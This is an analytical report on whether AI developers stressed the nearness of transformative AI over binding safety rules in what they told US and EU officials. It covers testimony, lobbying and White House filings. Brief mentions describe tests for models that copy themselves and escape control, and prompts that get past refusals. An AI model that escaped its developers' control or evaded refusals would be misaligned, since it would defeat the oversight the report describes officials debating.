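# Capability urgency and risk urgency in what AI companies tell governments

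## What are capability urgency and risk urgency?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) tell governments what the technology will soon do and what officials should do about it. They testify to legislatures, answer government consultations, write letters about particular bills, and send lobbyists and trade associations to private meetings. The most important companies here are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023, their statements have carried two messages that commentators often treat as one.

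Capability urgency is the message that transformative AI (roughly, AI that would change the economy and society as much as industrialisation did) is close, and that officials must act soon because of it. Risk urgency is the message that the dangers of advanced AI need binding rules soon, meaning enforceable legal duties on developers rather than voluntary commitments. Both give officials a reason to hurry, which is probably why people confuse them. But an official who accepts only capability urgency might speed up permits for power stations, while one who accepts risk urgency would start drafting a law.

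### Forecast, danger, request

A statement to officials can contain a forecast of what AI will do and when, a danger, and a request, and each can appear without the others. "Very powerful AI by 2028" is a forecast, and on its own it supports no particular policy. A speaker who uses it to argue for more data centres has to add that the country that builds first will benefit. An argument for licensing needs the claims that such systems are dangerous and that developers will not contain the danger unless the law makes them. Someone can sincerely believe the forecast and reject the argument for licensing, so a company that presses capability urgency without risk urgency has not contradicted itself, and the gap alone does not prove bad faith.

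Companies often describe a danger to officials, sometimes in frightening detail, and then ask for voluntary testing or more research. Describing a danger to officials without asking for a binding rule against it is called risk acknowledgement. It causes most of the disagreement about what companies have said, because readers who count mentions of danger find much more alarm than readers who count requests for law.

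### A coding rule

Five questions, put to each statement, keep the parts separate:

1. Does the speaker give a date for transformative AI, or claim that it is near?
2. Does the speaker name a severe danger from AI itself?
3. Does the speaker ask for a duty on developers?
4. Who would enforce that duty?
5. Does the speaker attach a condition to the request, or put it off?

A statement counts as capability urgency if the answer to question 1 is yes and the speaker asks officials to act soon for that reason. The request can be for any action, including building power lines. A statement counts as risk urgency if it describes a severe danger and calls for a duty, with a means of enforcement and no postponement. A statement that describes a danger but doesn't meet the other conditions is risk acknowledgement.

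Some of the answers take judgement. For severity, a usable list appears in a June 2026 question-and-answer document from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), who co-wrote a draft federal bill on frontier AI. The list covers cybersecurity, biosecurity, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and loss of control over AI systems. It does not include falling behind China, which should not count because that danger comes from a rival rather than from the technology.

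Asking how a request would be enforced shows whether it is vague. Under the same draft, state attorneys general would share enforcement with the federal attorney general. The bill that followed in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, goes further in one section. According to a summary by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), a developer that violated a federal order restricting a model over an imminent catastrophic risk would face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. An outside audit that a company invites and can call off is also "oversight", but it isn't a binding rule. A speaker who asks Congress for a legal requirement without saying who would enforce it should still get credit, with the gap noted, but one who asks for "standards" or a "framework" that nobody could enforce should not.

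Here are three invented sentences, which no company wrote, to show the rule at work:

- Power plants: "AI that outperforms most experts will arrive within three years, and Washington must approve new power plants now or China will get there first."
- Voluntary tests: "Advanced models could help someone make a biological weapon, and we are glad to work with government scientists on voluntary tests."
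- Licence: "AI that outperforms most experts is two years away and could help a novice make a biological weapon, so Congress should pass a law this year that bars its release without a licence and lets a federal regulator fine violators."

| Question | Power plants | Voluntary tests | Licence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date or nearness? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Severe danger from AI? | No | Yes | Yes |
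| Duty on developers? | No | No | Yes |
| Enforcer? | None | None | Federal regulator |
| Conditional or deferred? | Does not arise | Does not arise | Neither |
| Result | Capability urgency | Risk acknowledgement | Both urgencies |

Small changes in wording can affect how a sentence is coded. Suppose the licence sentence asked for the law "once scientists agree on how to test for the danger" instead of this year. That would defer the request, so the sentence would show risk acknowledgement rather than risk urgency. It would also no longer show capability urgency, because the speaker would no longer want officials to act soon. If the speaker instead added "provided that no state may pass its own law", the sentence would still ask for a binding rule now, but a coder should record the condition next to the score because it might remove more regulation than the request would add.

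Readers will sometimes disagree on scores. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) coded citations in public comments on AI policy. Its four raters agreed perfectly on each citation's type, but less well on where it began and ended (a kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement). Requests for a duty are harder to spot than citations, so borderline cases need the speaker's own words beside the score.

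### Four combinations, two critiques and a hypothesis

A company might press both kinds of urgency, saying that powerful AI is two years away and could be catastrophic, so legislators should pass a licensing law this session. It might press only capability urgency, arguing that the technology is about to arrive and that the company therefore needs electricity, chips, government contracts and freedom from regulation. This position has a silent version, which doesn't mention danger, and a version with risk acknowledgement, which briefly covers the danger and the company's voluntary tests. Pressing only risk urgency is less familiar but still coherent. A developer could say nothing about transformative AI and still argue that models already on sale help criminals hack hospitals, and that Congress should make developers liable. A company that presses neither treats AI as ordinary software that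 is useful, improving and adequately covered by existing law.

In this report, "the asymmetry" means the disputed pattern in which AI companies stress capability urgency to governments and play down risk urgency. Two criticisms of the companies are relevant to this pattern, and they seem to conflict.

The inflation critique is the charge that developers' forecasts led officials to believe AI was more capable, or would arrive sooner, than the evidence showed.

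The deflation critique is the charge that developers made officials believe the dangers, or the need for rules, were smaller than the evidence showed. It concerns what developers told governments about the danger and what they asked governments to do.

The hypothesis, in a form that evidence could refute, is that frontier developers consistently showed the asymmetry between 2023 and December 2026. "Consistently" has to mean every frontier developer, in every year, with every audience (the White House, Congress, federal agencies and state legislatures). If one developer pressed Congress for an enforceable law in one year, the hypothesis would be false. The weaker claim that the pattern was common could still be true despite several such exceptions, but anyone who makes it needs to count who said what, when and to whom.

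A company's silence about a danger counts as muting only when the danger was relevant and the company could have asked for a rule. For example, a company that answers a question about electricity supply without mentioning biological weapons has not muted anything.

Trade associations lobby on behalf of their members. For example, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the president of the Computer & Communications Industry Association as speaking for its member companies in Washington. A letter from such a group is evidence about its members, but weaker evidence than a letter a member signed, because members can disagree and the letter may not show it.

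### Where companies speak, and about what

A request for comment is a government agency's public invitation to send it written comments. When a US agency wants to issue a rule, the law generally requires it to publish the proposal, take comments and consider them before settling the final text. An agency can also ask the public questions without proposing a rule. The AI Action Plan submissions answered a request of this second kind. Companies and others sent them to the White House by 15 March 2025 to say what its AI plan should contain.

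Comments suit the coding rule well because they are written, dated and signed, but they are less useful as a guide to evidence. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal requests and proposals concerning AI. They found that, for comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. The business category includes every sort of firm that commented, so the finding may not hold for frontier developers. It is still a reason to check what evidence supports a forecast in a company's filing besides the company's own authority. Comments also reveal little about influence. Tran and colleagues cite earlier work on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

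In congressional testimony, by contrast, a committee calls witnesses, who file a written statement and then answer members' questions aloud. The statement is as polished as any other filing, but the questioning is often more revealing because a senator can ask a chief executive outright whether he wants a licensing law, and the transcript records the answer, even if it is evasive.

Many of the companies' requests concern preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. The US Constitution allows this by making federal law supreme. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) explains that Congress can override state law explicitly, and that courts can also infer that it meant to, for instance where a state law obstructs a federal aim. A federal law can set a ceiling, which state rules may not exceed, or a floor, which lets states keep stricter rules. If a state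 requires outside audits of AI models and a new federal law requires only a published safety plan, the audit requirement survives under a floor but not under a ceiling. So a company that asks for "one national standard" may be asking for more binding rules than exist today or for fewer, depending on what the federal law would require and which state laws it would remove.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) noted in December 2026 that states have acted on AI in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation. The federal attempts to override them in the preceding year were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that none of these is a statute.

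The US government body that tests AI models is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department, and has had three names. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025). The Commerce Department presented that change as a break with regulation, writing in its announcement, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*). By late October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

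Coders can misread that newest name as a claim about how near the technology is. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a 2026 executive order directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". A company that uses the new term in a letter to an agency may only be adopting the official vocabulary.

The body has depended on cooperation under every name it has had. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its work as voluntary agreements with developers, voluntary standards and unclassified evaluations, with no power to compel a test or block a release. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press report of November 2026 in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The same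 report says OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. That request may be useful, but under the coding rule it contains no duty on developers.

### What the public record leaves out

The largest gap is private briefings. A 2024 Associated Press story, which ABC News ran as *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, described AI lobbyists in Washington who brought slides and briefing papers, offered to explain the technology, and often asked for nothing. One lobbyist said the method was powerful because he was not asking a member to support or oppose a bill. He worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group concerned with AI's dangers, so developers are not the only ones who use the method. Such a briefing may contain a forecast and a view of the danger but no request, and outsiders cannot score any of it because they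 never see it.

The story also reported that most of these lobbyists mainly wanted to convince Washington that fears about AI were overblown. If so, the deflation critique accurately describes their lobbying. But about 460 organisations lobbied on AI in each of 2023 and 2024, including the Chamber of Commerce and the software company Intuit, so a reporter's summary of what most lobbyists wanted doesn't show what any one frontier developer told a particular senator.

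It is unclear whether the public record understates or overstates the asymmetry between capability urgency and risk urgency. It understates the asymmetry if companies resist rules harder in private than in public, and overstates it if they give officials graver warnings and ask for firmer rules in private. A finding that a company muted risk urgency therefore applies only to what it said in public.

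Both critiques also concern what officials came to believe, but filings show only what companies told them. An official may discount a company's forecast, or may have got the same view from someone else. Showing that developers caused a belief requires evidence from the official's side, such as memos, interviews or a change of position soon after a meeting.

Governments themselves withhold part of the record. Tran and colleagues had to file freedom-of-information requests for 146 comments that agencies had not posted. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by the following month, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, and officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, two former government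 officials told the Associated Press.

Some of this may still become public. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), incoming committee chairs have promised investigations that would cover AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House. Committees could subpoena briefing slides and internal emails that companies would not hand over in response to a request for comment, but the new majorities do not take over until January 2027.

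## Did the companies ask for binding rules in 2023?

In 2023 the chief executives of two frontier developers asked the US Senate for enforceable law, which makes that year the hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis. Sam Altman of OpenAI testified on 16 May, about six months after his company released ChatGPT. Dario Amodei of Anthropic testified before the same subcommittee on 25 July.

### The Senate testimony

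Altman's opening statement was mild. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rush transcript of the May hearing, he told senators that the benefits of the tools OpenAI had released "vastly outweigh the risks". He called government intervention critical for "increasingly powerful models" and said the US government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for models above a capability threshold. He mentioned "serious risks" but named no severe ones, and he gave no date for transformative AI.

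He was firmer under questioning. When Senator John Kennedy asked what rules he would write, Altman proposed three. The first was an agency that would license the most powerful systems and could "take that license away", a phrase TIME quoted in a video caption beside Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). The second was a set of tests that a model would have to pass before release, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's computers. The third was audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. The wording of the last two comes from a reposted transcript, Hygo News' *Samuel Altman CEO OpenAI ChatGPT on AI regulations Senate hearing*, and may not be exact.

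In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei told senators that Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts, studying whether language models could supply the steps in causing biological harm that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. Models at the time could fill in some of those steps, "incompletely and unreliably". He said the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. He treated the power of a system as roughly the product of the three, which on his figures grows about 6 to 20 times a year. If the trend held, he warned, there was a substantial risk that AI could supply all the missing steps within two to three years, unless someone put safeguards in place.

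The growth figures measure what goes into a model, but they don't show when a model will be able to help with a particular biological task. For that, the forecast relied on Anthropic's judgement of its own study. Amodei described the study only in outline and offered senators a private briefing on the rest.

He asked the government to require new models to pass safety tests during development and again before release, giving priority to national security dangers. He suggested that NIST, the government's standards institute, oversee this. Although his company sells AI, he added that strict standards might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome". He also wanted the government to protect the US lead by securing the supply of chips and chip-making equipment.

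| Question | Altman's opening | Altman's answer to Kennedy | Amodei's written testimony |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date or nearness? | No | No | Yes, two to three years |
| Severe danger from AI? | Not specified | Yes, models that copy themselves and escape | Yes, biological attack |
| Duty on developers? | Suggested | Yes | Yes |
| Enforcer? | None named | New licensing agency | NIST, penalties not stated |
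| Conditional or deferred? | Capability threshold | Capability threshold | Neither |
| Result | Risk acknowledgement | Risk urgency | Both urgencies |

Two of these scores are open to argument. Altman's threshold counts here as a limit on scope rather than a postponement, because it restricted which models would need a licence, not when Congress should act. But if no model then on sale crossed the threshold, nobody would have needed a licence at first. Amodei's choice of NIST leaves enforcement unresolved, because NIST does measurement and does not punish companies. He also called the science of testing AI immature, which could have been a reason to wait, but he asked for research money alongside the mandate and did not make the mandate depend on it.

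Even with those doubts, the testimony refutes the strict form of the hypothesis. In his answer to Kennedy, Altman pressed for rules and made no forecast, which is nearly the reverse of the asymmetry.

A company risks little by asking for a law that is unlikely to pass soon, and PBS's *Watch live OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping AI rules. But Altman said that oversight should fall mainly on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI, according to GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies*. Some critics think licensing would have protected those same companies from competitors. The industry was also divided that spring over whether to ask for a regulator. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside Altman, urged Congress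 to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and SecurityWeek reported that she disagreed with his proposal for an AI regulator.

### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

On 20 June 2023, five weeks after Altman's testimony, Perrigo reported in TIME that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's draft AI Act. He had obtained records from the European Commission, the EU's executive, through freedom-of-information requests. The draft imposed its strictest requirements, such as traceability and human oversight, on systems it classed as "high risk".

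The main document is a seven-page white paper that OpenAI sent to officials in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. It contains four requests:

- The draft exempted providers of general-purpose AI that ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions, but not if they had good reason to expect misuse. OpenAI objected that this would reward companies for not looking. It proposed exempting any provider that also assessed misuse periodically and took "reasonable" measures against it.
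- An amendment in the European Parliament would have made text generators high risk if their output could pass for human writing. OpenAI wanted it dropped, and suggested relying on the Act's labelling duties.
- The draft required a new official assessment after any substantial change to a system. OpenAI wanted to exclude changes made for safety, and accepted that a provider should undo such a change if it turned out to cause harm.
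- OpenAI wanted the hiring and education categories narrowed to systems that materially affect someone's prospects, so that drafting a job description or an exam question would not count.

The objection about misuse was a good one, since a company should not be better off for knowing less about its product. OpenAI also supported a fast procedure for adding new high-risk uses to the Act's list, which suggests it did not only want to cut the Act back. But every change it drafted would have narrowed a duty or widened an exemption.

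On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament approved a text that left out the language treating general-purpose systems as inherently high risk and the amendment on human-seeming text. Providers of "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large quantities of data, got a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training material. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported this separate category. Legislators also added an exemption for systems that merely aid human decisions. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said it "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

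Perrigo called this the final text, but it was Parliament's negotiating position. The law the EU eventually enacted does put duties on general-purpose models. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) describes a narrower class of these models, those with high-impact capabilities. Most of the general-purpose duties were due to take effect in August 2025, according to OpenAI's *A Primer on the EU AI Act*. So OpenAI avoided the high-risk label in June 2023 but did not escape regulation.

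The documents prove that OpenAI asked for these changes but not that it caused them, because others wanted much the same. Google and Microsoft had argued that the burden should fall on companies that use AI for high-risk purposes, not on those that build general-purpose systems. In October 2022 the US government warned the EU that risk-management duties on general-purpose providers would be very burdensome and sometimes impossible to meet, according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). A group of trade associations had also responded to the French proposal that OpenAI answered, in BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*. ChatGPT's popularity then surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024), and that alone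 gave them a reason to rethink the draft.

The white paper is also not an example of the asymmetry, because under the coding rule it shows neither capability urgency nor risk urgency. In it, OpenAI gave no date for transformative AI and asked for nothing because such AI was near. The dangers it discussed were misuse in ordinary applications, disinformation and deepfakes, none of which is on this report's list of severe dangers.

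A meeting on 31 March 2023, six weeks before Altman's testimony, gives the deflation critique more support. OpenAI staff told Commission officials that ChatGPT's instructions could be adjusted so that it refused, for example, to explain how to make dangerous substances. This was true but incomplete. Perrigo noted that researchers had shown carefully worded prompts could get past such refusals.

Google DeepMind and Meta also lobbied in Brussels, according to the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI's dangers. It says both opposed strict duties on general-purpose models in 2022 and 2023, and Meta also sought exemptions for open-source systems. It found no public information on any such lobbying by Anthropic. Its entry for OpenAI wrongly describes lobbying in 2023 about models like GPT-4. The white paper in the TIME story it cites dates from 2022 and concerns GPT-3 and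 the image generator DALL·E.

### What the companies promised and what they backed

On 21 July 2023, four days before Amodei testified, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the start-up Inflection AI. *Lab Statements on AI Governance* (Wei, Moulange and colleagues, 2023), which compares developers' public statements about regulation, includes these commitments. The companies promised to have people attack their models before release to find flaws (red-teaming), coordinate with one another on safety, and improve their cybersecurity. They also promised to publish information about their models' risks, pay outsiders who found security holes, and develop watermarks for AI-generated audio and video.

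No statute backed the commitments, and they gave no regulator the power to inspect or fine companies. A company that skipped its red-teaming would have broken its word and faced bad publicity. The testing promise was also weak, because a company could test a model, find a serious problem and release the model anyway without breaking the promise. Amodei pointed to this gap in his testimony when he said that legislation could go further by requiring models to pass the tests. Signing the commitments therefore counts as risk acknowledgement at most.

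Wei and colleagues also recorded which binding measures three of the signatories had supported:

| Proposal | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licensing or registration | Yes | Nothing found | Registration before large training runs |
| Independent evaluation before release | Yes | Yes | Yes, "eventually" mandatory |
| Review before training | Independent | Internal | Registration |
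| Limit on computing power for new models | Yes | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| Global AI regulator | Yes | Nothing found | Nothing found |

Each of the three companies backed licensing, evaluation or both. Google DeepMind supported evaluation without licensing, and Google favoured a "hub and spoke" arrangement, with NIST at the centre advising existing regulators. OpenAI, whose lobbying in Brussels TIME had just revealed, had endorsed the most restrictive measures of the three. The word "eventually" in Anthropic's entry suggests that Amodei asked the Senate for more than his company had asked for elsewhere.

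The researchers spent nine hours on the comparison, and a blank means only that they found nothing. Several of OpenAI's entries rest on blog posts rather than on anything it sent to a government. The comparison omits Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and xAI also did not sign the White House commitments.

### Rules in general, or rules for later?

Leufer told TIME that OpenAI asks politicians to regulate it and boasts of its safety work. When someone proposes making that work the legal minimum, he said, the company refuses.

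The other reading is that the companies wanted rules for future systems but not for current products. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, published in the same month as Altman's testimony, argued that companies should be free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits, and compared the risks of existing systems to those of other internet technologies. For systems above the threshold, it proposed an international authority, modelled on the UN's nuclear watchdog, that could inspect them and restrict their deployment. That passage, reproduced in *Linkpost Governance of superintelligence by OpenAI*, says only that the world would "eventually" need such a body. A later OpenAI post, *AI progress and recommendations*, makes the same distinction and favours minimal new burdens on almost all uses of today's technology.

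An OpenAI spokesperson told TIME that policymakers had asked for the company's views in September 2022 and that it had commented on the draft EU AI Act as it then stood. The spokesperson said that the Act had since "evolved substantially" and that OpenAI had spoken publicly about the technology's advancing capabilities. The spokesperson also said OpenAI supported the EU's goal of safe AI, but TIME printed nothing from the company on whether its newer models should count as high risk.

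The second reading fits OpenAI's record up to mid-2023 better. A company can, without contradicting itself, support licensing for models that might escape control and object to paperwork for a tool that drafts job descriptions. The second reading fits Anthropic less well, because Amodei asked for mandatory tests on all new models, which would have covered Anthropic's next release.

OpenAI's position is weak because *Governance of superintelligence* put no number on the threshold. A threshold that rises with each new model would never bind anyone, which is effectively what Leufer described. A bill aimed only at the most powerful models is a better test, because we would expect OpenAI to resist it only on the first reading. California's SB 1047 was such a bill in 2024, and OpenAI opposed it, according to the Future of Life Institute. That isn't decisive, since a company can oppose a state law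 and still want a federal one. But when Altman next testified to Congress, in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow down American AI, Fortune (2025) reported.

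## What did the companies tell the White House in March 2025?

On 6 February 2025, two weeks after an executive order called for an AI Action Plan, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a request for submissions on the plan, putting the same question to all the developers. Anthropic answered on 6 March, and OpenAI and Google answered on 13 March. These filings allow the cleanest comparison in the record because the companies wrote to the same officials on the same subject within about a week, so neither the audience nor the date explains the differences between the filings.

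The White House's question was a leading one. According to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, the page where a federal computing-research office posted the answers, the plan's purpose was to sustain American "AI dominance" and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies. President Trump had already revoked his predecessor's order on AI, and in February Vice President Vance had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Platformer's column on the filings, *America crafts an AI action plan*, concluded that the companies had understood what the administration wanted and responded accordingly.

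Even so, respondents could ask for rules, and some did. *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School study of the comments (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), reports that the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights proposed legally enforceable bias audits. A developer could have asked for a similar rule on biological weapons. If it named such a danger but asked for no rule, that counts as muting, whatever the reason.

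### How near they said AGI was

OpenAI (2025) began by telling the White House that the American AI sector "approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI)" while the Chinese Communist Party is determined to overtake that sector by 2030. OpenAI did not define AGI, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It also gave no date for AGI, though a hurried official could think it had forecast AGI for 2030.

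As evidence of rapid progress, OpenAI offered three "scaling principles":

- A model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it.
- The cost of a given level of capability falls about tenfold every 12 months.
- The time computers take to beat humans at a new benchmark (a standard test) has fallen from 20 years to five, and then to one or two.

The logarithm means that equal gains in intelligence need ever larger amounts of resources. If ten times the computing yields one step, two steps take a hundred times. OpenAI countered that it believed the economic and social value of each step grows faster than exponentially, but it gave no data. On cost, its example was a 150-fold fall in the price per token (the fragments of text that models process) between early 2023 and mid-2024. That is much faster than its rule of a tenfold fall each year, which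 would give only about thirtyfold over eighteen months. The three principles are reasons to expect improvement, and OpenAI used them as reasons to invest, but none of them measures how far today's systems are from AGI.

Anthropic (2025) used the term "powerful AI" instead of AGI, and defined it as a system that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and use any digital tool that an office worker can. It would also work alone on complex tasks for hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. The forecast is bold, but an official could later check whether it had come true.

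Anthropic predicted the arrival of powerful AI with three degrees of confidence. In its filing, it wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", and also that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. These statements are compatible, since the first gives the earliest likely date and the second a deadline. But in its web summary of the filing, Anthropic wrote that it expected powerful AI systems "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". This wording turns the earliest likely date into the expected one and leaves out most of 2027. Anthropic attributes the summary's forecast to Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which the filing also cites.

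The difference matters for the inflation critique because anyone who judges Anthropic by the web page will think it gave the White House a firmer forecast than it did, although officials could read the page too. How firmly Anthropic made the forecast is a separate question from whether it was accurate.

Google's twelve-page filing, *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), was much more reserved. It mentioned "progress toward Artificial General Intelligence" once and gave no date. Its numbers were about electricity. Google said that the computing needed for training had historically doubled every six months, and cited projections that data centres' demand for power would rise by nearly 40 gigawatts worldwide between 2024 and 2026. It based its case for urgency on competition, saying that America's lead was "not assured". Even if Google believed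 that AGI was near, officials could not have learned that from the filing.

In a passage quoted by Platformer, Meta told the White House that open-source models, which anyone can download and build on, were essential to winning the AI race against China. Microsoft emphasised its own investment of more than $50 billion in American AI infrastructure in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI*. In these accounts and the extracts in the Harvard study, neither company gives a date for transformative AI or claims that it is near.

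### Whose AI was dangerous?

Anthropic gave the most specific warning. It told the White House that its own model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development. Anthropic had found this in internal tests and confirmed it in voluntary exercises with the American and British government institutes that test AI. It expected dramatic advances over the next two to four years, especially in capabilities relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks.

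Anthropic also reported that R1, a model released that year by the Chinese company DeepSeek, had answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the person asking was plainly malicious. It added that R1 itself did not have capabilities that mattered directly to national security. That was a fair qualification, because a model can answer such questions without giving answers that work.

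OpenAI wrote at greater length about DeepSeek and hardly mentioned its own models. It warned that the Chinese government could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm, and that those models more readily explain how to commit identity fraud and intellectual property theft. OpenAI barely acknowledged the risks of frontier models in general, mentioning them in one bullet point as "cyber, CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). There it asked the government to give American companies tools and classified intelligence to deal with those risks.

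Google named the same dangers, first as a subject for research with the national laboratories and then as areas where the government should be able to test frontier models. It also complained that AI policymaking had "paid disproportionate attention to the risks" for too long, and welcomed the new administration's change of direction. That remark is some of the best evidence for the deflation critique in these filings, because Google was telling officials how much weight to give to danger as a whole.

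In the published extracts, Meta warned that export controls on open models would let Chinese companies set the world's standard and embed authoritarian values in it. Platformer pointed out that Meta did not mention that researchers had used its own open model, Llama, to build applications for the Chinese military. That use is directly relevant to the export controls Meta was arguing against. Carvão and colleagues reported that Microsoft warned of threats from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Under the coding rule, neither company's warning counts as describing a severe danger from AI itself.

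### What they asked for

OpenAI proposed that AI companies could work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", letting officials learn about their models' capabilities and risks. In return, the companies would get classified threat intelligence, an easier route to government contracts, and protection from liability. That protection would include preemption of state rules on frontier model security, and OpenAI gave California's SB 1047 as an example. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that preemption would need an act of Congress.

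OpenAI's proposal is a ceiling with no federal duties. Companies would have some reason to participate, since OpenAI proposed protecting participants from state law, and companies that stayed out would presumably remain subject to it. But participants would not have to pass any test, and OpenAI did not propose letting the government stop a release.

One of OpenAI's principles comes closer to a duty. Under it, developers and users would have freedom in exchange for following "clear, common-sense technical standards" that help keep AI safe, and would face consequences if they didn't. OpenAI did not say who would write the standards or what the consequences would be. Elsewhere, the filing does propose an actual requirement for AI companies, but it is to give public universities a meaningful amount of computing power.

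Anthropic wrote that if there was evidence that AI systems posed critical national security risks, developers "should be required to test their systems for these risks". Under this proposal, developers would not have to pass the tests. Anthropic said the country must first equip the government to produce and weigh the evidence needed for that decision. The government would therefore build testing capacity, gather evidence and deliberate on it before deciding whether to make testing compulsory. Anthropic set no deadline for any of these steps and named no enforcer.

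There is a reasonable case for that order, because a testing law might be useless if the officials who write it can't run the tests. Anthropic recommended practical steps: keep the AI Safety Institute, have NIST design national security evaluations, pay for secure computing, and hire people who understand both AI and weapons. But the filing's passage about Claude 3.7 Sonnet already contained some evidence, and Anthropic did not say whether findings like that would be enough or how much worse they would have to get.

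Anthropic was far less tentative about exports. It asked the administration to control the H20, a chip that companies could still sell to China, and to lower the number of advanced chips that buyers in many countries could order without review. It also wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign agreements before hosting more than 50,000 American chips. These rules would be binding, and the Commerce Department's export bureau already existed to enforce them, but they would apply to chip sellers and foreign governments.

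Anthropic's "strong" recommendation of export restrictions on certain model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is harder to classify. This report does not count it as risk urgency because its stated purpose was to keep the technology from adversaries and preserve the American lead, and a developer could comply fully and still release a dangerous model at home. A reader could still argue that it shows risk urgency, since the restrictions would bind developers with no delay. The other companies were less supportive of the idea. OpenAI wrote of controls on model weights "if any", and Meta opposed them for open models.

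Google wanted the Commerce Department to create voluntary evaluations for major AI risks. It also wanted Congress to override state laws that affect frontier models and set up a national framework, but it did not describe what the framework would require. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) noted that Google preferred to build on existing regulation of AI applications rather than pass new laws. Google also proposed that a developer's home government test the developer's most sensitive models once, and that other countries accept the result.

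Google argued that developers should not be liable for customers' misuse of their models, because they often can't see or control what customers do. Platformer interpreted this as Google not wanting to be held responsible if a future model helped someone create a new pathogen. Google's argument is sensible when a customer writes fraudulent emails, but weaker for pathogens, because a developer can test a model's knowledge of them before selling access, and Google itself was asking for tests in this area.

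Meta wanted an executive order declaring that training on public data is fair use. It also wanted federal agencies to use open models more, and relief from conflicting state laws. Microsoft asked for faster permits for data centres and energy projects, a stronger grid, and access to government data. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft also supported laws against deepfake fraud, though these aren't aimed at a severe danger.

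| Company | Forecast | Danger named | Request on rules | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | US "approaches" AGI, no date | China's rise, DeepSeek, a brief mention of cyber and CBRN | Voluntary partnership, preemption of state frontier-security rules | Capability urgency, risk acknowledgement |
| Anthropic | "As soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Biological weapons, cyberattacks | Government testing capacity first, possible testing duty later | Capability urgency, risk acknowledgement |
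| Google | "Progress toward" AGI, no date | CBRN, cyberattacks | Voluntary evaluations, preemption of state frontier laws | Risk acknowledgement |
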